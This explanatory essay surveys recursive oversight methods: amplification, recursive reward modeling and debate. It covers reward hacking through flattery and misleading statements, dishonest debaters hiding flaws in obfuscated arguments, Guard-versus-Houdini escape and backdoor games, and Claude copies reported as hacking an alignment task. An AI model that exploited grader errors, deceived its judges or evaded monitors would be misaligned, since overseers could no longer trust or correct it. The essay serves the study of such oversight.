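# Recursive Oversight as a Recommended Research Direction: Amplification, Recursive Reward Modeling and Debate

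## What Anthropic's 2025 list recommends and why

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. In each method, a model that people could train only imperfectly helps them judge the next model, or another copy of itself, better than they could alone. Researchers proposed the three best-known versions in 2018. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it among copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the combined answer. In recursive reward modeling, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate a model that is learning a harder one. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, whose verdict becomes the score for training.

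In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of safety problems that it hoped outside researchers would take up. The list includes a short entry on recursive oversight. The problem behind that entry arises even in ordinary training, without any recursion.

### Why training needs a reliable grader

Developers do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward signal, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. Sometimes a program can compute the score by running code against tests or comparing a result with an answer key. No such program exists for essays, research plans and advice, so developers ask human raters which of two outputs is better, train a second model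 to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Alternatively, they have another AI model grade the outputs.

The grader has to be able to tell a good output from a bad one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client wanted, and their work would give the developer only a single label. More time might not help at all in grading a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because the program plays better than the person grading it.

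Scalable oversight is the general problem of finding a form of supervision that keeps working when the AI is more capable than its supervisors. Anthropic names three difficulties with the reward signal at the frontier of human knowledge. The signal can become noisy, because the problems are hard and experts disagree about the solution even where they agree that one exists. It can contain systematic errors, for instance because human overseers make mistakes. It can also be too expensive to collect in quantity when every label takes a specialist's time or an experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that developers typically collect human labels outside the training run. This delays training, and the labels increasingly describe what an earlier version of the model did.

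Noise is a smaller problem than shared bias, since random mistakes tend to cancel when enough people grade the same output. The biases of human judges are highly correlated across time and between judges, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A larger panel would mostly repeat the same biases.

Anthropic regards systematic errors as the most challenging case once the model is smart enough to learn them. It compares the model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give answers that the teacher will mark highly, even some the student knows are flawed. R is the reward signal developers have, such as fallible annotators' judgments of what is correct, and R* is the signal they want but cannot get, such as what is actually correct. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference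 may sometimes be harmless in training. But a model that understands human error well can predict R − R*, and training on R may then teach it to seek out cases where R exceeds R*.

Length is a small, well-documented example. Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to score longer responses higher, whether or not the responses are better. In Anthropic's notation, R rewards length itself and R* does not, so a model can increase its reward by padding its responses.

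Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user, bragging and misleading statements as typical results. The reward keeps rising while real performance falls. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't measure real performance, so they can't simply stop training when it peaks. Accepting a bad answer also does more damage than rejecting a good one. As Elasky and colleagues observe, a judge who rejects a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas one who accepts a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is good enough.

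### From R to R′

Anthropic frames recursive oversight as a question: "Can we achieve good oversight by bootstrapping from bad oversight?" Developers start with an imperfect signal R, such as a human evaluator's approval. They then build a pipeline that produces an improved signal, R′, possibly with help from AI assistants trained using R. Anthropic writes that developers can ideally repeat this process to obtain R″, R‴ and so on.

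Two rounds might go as follows. Raters approve or reject a first model's outputs, and the model trains on these verdicts (R). That model then helps the raters, for example by pointing out mistakes they would have missed, and their verdicts with its help are R′. A stronger model trained on R′ gives better help, and the raters' verdicts with that help are R″. This approach is attractive because supervision could improve along with the models even if the raters' unaided judgment does not.

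Recursive oversight works only if each signal is closer to R* than the one before, and the definition doesn't guarantee this. The first helper learned from R, including R's errors. If it learned to produce answers that raters like rather than accurate ones, R′ could be worse than R.

Anthropic gives two examples of such pipelines. The first, task decomposition, breaks a difficult task into subtasks that people can supervise effectively. Anthropic cites the 2018 amplification paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues and a 2021 successor. The second, adversarial techniques, pits AI systems against each other. These techniques include debate and the prover-verifier game, in which a weak but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover, and the prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can follow. Anthropic says it hopes that such games have only one equilibrium,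 a state in which no player gains by changing strategy, and that the model performs as well as it can in that state.

Debate fits the formula in a slightly unusual way. R is what the judge would decide after reading only the answer, and R′ is what the same judge decides after also hearing the objections to it. Developers don't need an earlier generation of assistants, because the critic can be a copy of the model being trained.

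The entry doesn't mention recursive reward modeling, although using assistants trained on R to help produce R′ describes it fairly well. The omission matters little, since Shah and colleagues group the scheme with iterated amplification and note that both have much in common with debate. UK AISI refers readers to the 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues that introduced it.

### Testing oversight with planted errors

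If R* is out of reach, it is hard to know whether R′ is any better than R. Anthropic's suggestion for studying systematic errors, in the entry just before the one on recursive oversight, is to work on tasks where R* is available and to withhold it from training. The Anthropic proposal has four steps:

1. Researchers take a model M and a correct reward signal R*, and introduce systematic errors into R* on purpose. The corrupted signal is R.
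2. They make sure that M understands the errors, for example with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) that explains some of them.
3. They train M on R. Before doing so they may apply an oversight technique, such as adding a debate to R or keeping only the episodes in which they are very confident that R is correct.
4. They measure M's performance on R*.

Suppose the task is a set of mathematics problems with an answer key. Researchers could change the marking so that a wrong answer passes whenever the solution cites a famous theorem, and tell M about the change. If M comes out of training citing theorems and getting the answers wrong, it has hacked the reward. If it does so less when a debate precedes the marking, the debate has improved the signal, and the difference in scores on the original answer key measures the improvement.

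Step 2 gives the model the exploit to make up for the limits of the models available for the experiment. The concern is a future model that understands its graders' weaknesses without help. If a weaker model failed to notice the flaw, a useless oversight technique would look effective.

However, experimenters know which errors they planted, and human mistakes about unsolved research questions are unlikely to reduce to a rule that fits in a prompt. In another design, a weaker AI model does the grading, so errors arise on their own, and the answer key is used only for evaluation. Kenton and colleagues used this design to train a model with debate and found less reward hacking than without debate. This is closer to a human overseer's situation, but the experimenters don't know in advance what the errors are.

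### How strong the recommendation is

Anthropic describes the post as a "tasting menu". Members of its Alignment Science team wrote up problems they considered important, and the team sorted them into categories. Anthropic warns that the post is neither comprehensive nor a list of work the team is doing, coordinating or supporting. For many of the directions, the team would like to see progress but has no capacity to invest.

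Recursive oversight is one of four unranked entries under scalable oversight in Anthropic's list. Anthropic notes that substantial work exists and that the team would be "excited to see more". It proposes no particular experiments for recursive oversight, though it does in the next entry. The recommendation is therefore mild, and closer to an invitation than a research plan.

The neighboring entries in Anthropic's list also offer alternatives for readers who expect recursive oversight to fail. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on an imperfect signal, without improving the signal, and hope the model will outperform its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using the much weaker GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4's training. Honesty researchers look for signs, partly in a model's internal representations, that the model believes what it is saying,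 so that overseers could rely on its knowledge where they cannot check its answers.

The work that Anthropic cites on debate and prover-verifier games includes papers from 2018 and 2023 and three from 2024, so the list did not revive the idea. "Revival" fits task decomposition a little better, since the citations there stop at 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also worked on the subject before. He co-wrote both the debate paper and the amplification paper in 2018, while at OpenAI, and was the first author of the 2016 paper that researchers still cite for the problem of scalable oversight, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

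Anthropic does not seem to have followed up on the entry much. Through July 2026, the index of the Alignment Science blog, where Anthropic posted the list, shows no revised version and no later post devoted to debate or recursive oversight. Anthropic also publishes elsewhere, so the index may not include all of its follow-up work. It did study weak-to-strong supervision in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model under a weak one. The study scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and the Claude copies closed 97% after five more days. Their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's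 production training infrastructure. Some of the copies also hacked the task. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to ignore its teacher and pick that answer.

### Support from other institutions

Google DeepMind has committed itself more firmly than Anthropic did. Its approach, amplified oversight, aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. To address misalignment, the plan that Shah and colleagues set out in April 2025 first tries to achieve good oversight with the AI system's own help. Monitoring and security measures form a second line of defense in case the model is misaligned anyway. Shah and colleagues call the plan a research agenda with many open problems. They concede that when amplified oversight breaks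 hard questions into fairly simple ones, people may be systematically biased even on those.

Public money has since gone to alignment research. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, names Anthropic among the backers, so the company indirectly supports outside work of this kind. In Canada, the call for proposals in CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025) links to Anthropic's list. These programs cover alignment research as a whole, from cryptography to cognitive science, so their totals are weak evidence of how much money reaches recursive oversight. The same is true of the $160 million grant in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.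 Resolution is a new nonprofit for alignment theory, and its scientific leaders include Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper.

Irving's career is a reason not to count these endorsements as independent. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was AISI's chief scientist when the UK government launched the Alignment Project. A small group of people proposed these schemes in 2018, and some of its members have since led the institutions that recommend or fund the schemes. Even so, AISI's assessment is guarded. It ranks debate "among the most promising candidates" for scalable oversight, but in the same agenda it judges every existing debate protocol insufficient in at least some way.

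## Splitting tasks and whether errors compound

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling both rely on dividing up work. Someone who can't judge a hard task as a whole may still be able to judge its parts, or to judge the whole with help from models that handle the parts. Those models make mistakes, and much of the dispute about the two schemes is over whether those mistakes compound.

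### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Human judgments about the designs may be poor, and data on how a system turns out arrive a decade late. One round of amplification goes as follows:

1. A person, H, breaks the question into subquestions, such as how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Copies of the current model, X, answer them, and H uses their answers to write an answer to the original question.
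2. Another model learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers. It can then stand in for H, whose time is expensive.
3. The stand-in and copies of X work through many more questions.
4. X trains on these questions and the team's final answers. It learns to produce in one step what the team produced in several.

H uses the improved X in the next round. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. With X's help on those, H can answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

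In this version, the team's answer replaces the reward signal R. The only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies.

The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement. The teamwork can be very inefficient, because X can still learn from a team that does only 10% better than a single copy. The copies also don't have the office politics or conflicting preferences that human organizations have to manage.

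Their experiments tested the training loop but not this assumption. X learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program split them up in place of a person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because the team gets a question right only if X gets several subquestions right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

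### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from ordinary reward modeling, where the reward comes from a model of the user's preferences. The user trains a first agent, A₁, this way. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂'s outputs during A₂'s training, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on.

Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read every novel in full. A helper agent could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train the helper with ordinary reward modeling and then use its reports to score the novels.

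Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as working it out, but they expect it to hold if the user also demands an explanation. The user must also cover every aspect of the task when dividing up the evaluation. For example, if no helper checks the plot for contradictions, an agent writing a novel has no incentive to avoid them.

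Leike and colleagues describe their scheme as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. An imitator mostly reproduces what its team would have written, including the errors, whereas an agent trained on reward learns to produce whatever scores highest, which may be something no team member would have written. The agent can therefore surpass its teachers, but it can also hack the reward, which they call "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

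They also leave open whether errors accumulate. One agent's mistakes might cause larger mistakes in the next, or the training process might dampen them, for example by using several agents or training agents to look for mistakes. They suggest that if the errors stay bounded, one could argue that the whole chain is safe with reasoning similar to mathematical induction, where each agent's trustworthiness supports that of the next.

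### A test on whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied these ideas at OpenAI, on a team that Leike and Christiano managed. They trained GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, to summarize entire books, mostly novels.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary remained. It trained on sample summaries people wrote and on their comparisons between pairs of its own summaries. People could provide this data without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

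The final evaluation used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and graded the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, grades that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones.

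Errors accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage, partly because people graded each summary only against the text it summarized. If that text was a mistaken summary, a new summary could faithfully repeat the mistake and still earn a good grade. Splitting the books also caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

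More training at the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained on only the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than its predecessor. But improvements traveled upward as well as errors, since extra training on individual passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

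Wu and colleagues did not train a model to go straight from book to summary, a step that would have completed a round of amplification. In 2022 several of them worked on models that write critiques to help human evaluators, which is closer to the critic's role in debate. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up to summarize it, but a person who hasn't read the novel still needs help judging the summary.

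### How fast errors could grow

Errors can enter when a person splits a task and when one generation of models helps train the next. Two examples with invented numbers show how much the effect of these errors depends on the details.

Suppose a person splits a question into three parts, then keeps splitting each part into three, for four rounds in total. This gives 81 parts. If each part has a 1% chance of being answered wrong and a single error spoils the final answer, the chance that the final answer is right is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. Now suppose the person takes the majority answer from three independent attempts at each part. A part is then wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and the final answer is right about 98% of the time.

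That gain depends on the attempts failing independently. If all three always fail together, the vote changes nothing and the figure goes back to 44%. If half of the errors are shared by all three attempts and the rest are independent, the figure is about 66%.

In the other illustration, the error rate starts at 5%, and each generation's rate is *a* times the previous one plus 2 percentage points of new error. If *a* is 0.5, each generation halves the error it inherits, and the rate settles at 4%. If *a* is 1.1, each generation increases the inherited error by 10%, and the rate reaches about 45% after ten generations. Keeping *a* below 1 prevents runaway growth but doesn't guarantee a low error rate, since at 0.9 the rate eventually settles at 20%.

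Christiano and colleagues' results on toy tasks are mildly encouraging about *a*. X learned from the answers of teams of its own copies, and its accuracy still rose. But the hand-written program split every question correctly and flagged a question as unanswerable when the replies contradicted each other, which human overseers will not do as dependably.

### Voting and its limits

Christiano proposes reducing random failures through reliability amplification, which would turn a model that fails with small probability ε into a similarly capable system that fails much less often. The textbook method is the three-way vote above, which triples the computation and reduces the failure rate from ε to roughly 3ε². Christiano's version uses approval voting, in which a voter can endorse more than one candidate. The main purpose is to reduce the small chance that a copy stops trying to do what its overseers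 want, because one such copy anywhere in a large tree could corrupt the final answer.

Majority voting helps only under certain conditions. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) restates the Condorcet jury theorem, the classical result behind majority voting, which assumes that voters choose between two options, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they decide independently. If a model gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about 65% of the time. Christiano treats inputs on which failure is likely as a separate problem, called security amplification, which aims to make such inputs harder to find.

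Independence is the harder condition to meet, because the voters in amplification are copies of one model. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, a theoretical study of voting among programs that play Go, shows that a diverse team approaches perfection as it grows, while a team of copies of a single program must keep making a significant number of mistakes. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* cites a system called MAKER, which completed a million steps without an error by using votes among independent samples, but a program could check those steps, which is not the case in scalable oversight. Voting also does not help with a flaw that no voter can find, a problem that recurs in debate as the obfuscated argument.

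### Whether all hard thinking splits

Some critics doubt that splitting tasks would work even if the parts were reliable. The fullest early statement of this doubt is *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it some months before the amplification paper appeared and published it with Christiano's replies.

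Yudkowsky's main point is that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. Kind people could operate a computer by hand, each following simple rules, while the program they run does something terrible that none of them understands. Christiano agrees, but argues that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. His plan is to start with weak agents free of harmful optimization and combine them without introducing any. He concedes that if the combined agents end up running a harmful optimization process, "we're back to square one".

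Yudkowsky also asks how people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who each work for one day, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He argues that they could learn algebra by evening, but the method requires understanding calculus. Passing notes would not help unless the notes amounted to a program that did the understanding for them. Christiano sees this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and proposes to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks.

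Yudkowsky also questions the training step. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but he argues that only an AI that was already dangerously powerful could produce one, and that safety might degrade quickly as the imitation gets worse. Christiano's proposal does not rely on perfect imitation, but it needs a way for a stronger overseer to see what a weaker model is doing and why, and a way to prevent rare catastrophic failures. Christiano calls both problems hard and says that proof that either was impossible to solve would largely defeat the approach. Amplification therefore cannot be a safety plan by itself, and the two largely agree on this.

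John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, bases a similar objection on the record of human organizations. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some problems split well. An alignment strategy built on splitting needs nearly all problems to split well, because one subproblem that people can't split can block the whole solution. Wentworth also expects large trees to select for persuasive messages over true ones. Someone far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is compelling enough, each level passes it on, even though everyone means well.

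One reply to Wentworth was that human organizations suffer from conflicting interests and expensive labor, whereas copies of a model could share one goal and work almost for free. Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people, most of them working toward the same goal, still struggled to coordinate, partly because it is hard to tell whose contribution mattered. A small experiment from 2018 partly supports each side. Programmers worked in relay, ten minutes each, on code that strangers had left them. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Amplification can tolerate that inefficiency but not problems that the relay never solves, and the experiment was too small to show how common those are.

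### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how a chain of overseers would perform, with each model checking a somewhat stronger one. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to escape it. They had language models of different strengths play four such games and rated each model's skill as Guard and as Houdini separately, using the Elo system from chess. They then fitted curves relating these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

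In a chain, a Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the Guard for the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time.

Adding steps creates more chances to fail but makes each step easier. To illustrate the formula from Engels and colleagues, suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and the final Houdini is 800 points stronger than the first Guard in general ability. A single step then succeeds about 9% of the time, two steps 25%, four steps 33% and eight steps 27%. Four steps work best of these, but still fail about two times in three. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that a single step is generally best.

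Their estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game, are as follows.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

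Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate has the highest success rate mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other three games. Its rate of 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The fitted curves are more encouraging for debate, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than defenders, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

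Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and used the fitted curves to calculate results for chains of steps. They also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. They warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors. Their formula counts each step as either a success or a failure, so a Guard that passes its test with a slight bias counts as a success even if it passes that bias on to the next model.

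## How debate is meant to work and where the argument can fail

Debate also divides a hard question into parts, but the judge rules on only one of them. Two debaters who disagree about the answer narrow their disagreement to that part. In the 81-part task from the previous section, with three branches at each of four levels, this takes four choices and one verdict. If the judge misjudges 1% of parts at random, the verdict is right 99% of the time, compared with 44% when all 81 parts have to be judged correctly. But this requires the honest debater to know where the flaw is, and much of the theory since 2018 deals with cases where the honest debater doesn't know.

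### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic version:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
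5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

The debaters can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched. A model that predicts the judge's verdicts can decide most of the debates, as in ordinary training on human ratings. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali after two statements and Alaska after three, so the debate continues until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. Alice loses if she switches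 her answer to Hawaii halfway through.

Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies is easy to beat, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Their rules don't force anyone to defend a false answer. A debater may also say that the question is too hard to settle, but then has to defend that position against the opponent.

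In basic amplification, a person has to think of good subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent has an incentive to find the weak point in the other side's argument. This partly answers the doubt about whether people can split hard problems, although every dispute still has to end in something the judge can evaluate.

### What the PSPACE result says

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI proposes solutions for the judge to check, the two can solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.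 Adding an opponent who replies to the proposal extends the range further, as does each additional round. With a polynomial number of rounds, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says four for 0 to 7 and three for 8 to 15. The first count is correct, so Bob, her opponent, challenges the second. They repeat this with the range he challenged, and after four rounds Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. A range of a million numbers would take 20 rounds.

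The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single mistake, and the judge checks that spot, so most of the bits the judge reads are directions for where to look.

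Both results assume optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, so in the prime-counting game Bob always knows which half contains the lie. If the numbers had hundreds of digits, no real model could count the primes in each half, and Bob would have to guess. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, and don't expect anyone to train models that can solve all of PSPACE.

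The judge in the theorem also makes no mistakes, whereas people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. The 99% figure for the 81-part task depends on the judge's mistakes being random. If the judge instead consistently gets 1% of all possible parts wrong, and a dishonest debater knows which ones, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 81 parts is among them. The debater will steer the debate to such a part whenever there is one, so accuracy on true answers falls back to 44%.

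Training might also fail to settle on honest play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to prevent debaters from changing the meaning of their earlier statements. It lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

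Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a 100-step argument in which one step is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the answer is wrong, but can't tell which step is false. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, 99 times in 100 the judge will see a correct step. Challenging 50 different steps would still give only a 50% chance of finding the false one.

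The judge can't solve the problem by always siding with the challenger, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a sound 100-step argument contains a mistake somewhere. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees some steps that check out and two debaters who disagree about the rest.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts: there are no prime factors below some number X, and none above it. At least one part is false, but reliably identifying which one would let the honest debater factor the number, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring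 is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. Their obfuscated arguments for physics questions were harder to tell apart from honest ones, and they could build one for every question they had been studying.

A debater can hide a flaw in its argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a related claim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then argues as if the claim were true, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the argument now contains false claims that the debater can use to support the answer.

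The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power, who could check every step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may verify arguments too long for a person to check alone, but perhaps only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or can tolerate a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and they expect iterated amplification to have the same limit.

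### Writing out the whole argument

In the first repair, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to one step, and a person checks only that step, so the debaters don't need to narrow the dispute over several rounds.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the same work, uses the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The first debater would write down which studies it found, its judgment of each study's methods, and every step of the statistical analysis. If it had wrongly accepted a badly flawed study, the opponent would point to its judgment of that study.

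An honest debater can win this game with only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater can check every step by predicting what a person would say about it, so nothing in the argument remains hidden.

The weakness is the length of the argument. A model may answer a question quickly by using rules of thumb learned from its training data, but an argument for that answer that people could check might be as long as the training data itself. The argument could be shortened by letting the first debater write steps that only an AI can evaluate and expanding only the step in dispute. But then a step may be too hard for either debater to evaluate, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

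### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a second repair, which keeps the narrowing but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes an argument. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find its flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
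2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

If Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, she gains and he loses an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the human verdict shows whether Bob was wrong. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. The stakes rise each round, so catching one error late can outweigh all of an honest Alice's earlier losses.

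In the 100-step example, Bob can now say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. He is off by only one percentage point on every other step, so Alice would have to point to the false step to earn much, and she doesn't know where it is either. In practice Alice would divide the 100 steps over several rounds, because in the proof Bob's workload grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

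However, Bob can use the same strategy against a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion depends on all of them, a dishonest Bob can reject the conclusion while giving each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can only show that each of his estimates is one percentage point too low.

The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption to be useful. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, contrast this with a claim about what most studies of a drug show. If two thirds of the studies find that the drug works, a quarter of those would have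 to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

They prove that if Alice knows the correct answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can guarantee herself a certain average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly what her correct answers earn, and running it takes not much more computation than hers. This second result holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments, so the protocol tends to reject a true answer when Alice has only an unstable argument for it.

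Stability also affects how many debates training needs. In a task with three parts at each of four levels, a challenger who guesses finds a single flaw about once in 81 debates. If each answer depends on the majority of its three parts, ρ is 1.5, and training needs on the order of 1.5⁴, or about five, debates to get a useful signal. If every part has to be right, as in the previous section, ρ is 3 and training needs on the order of 3⁴, or 81, debates.

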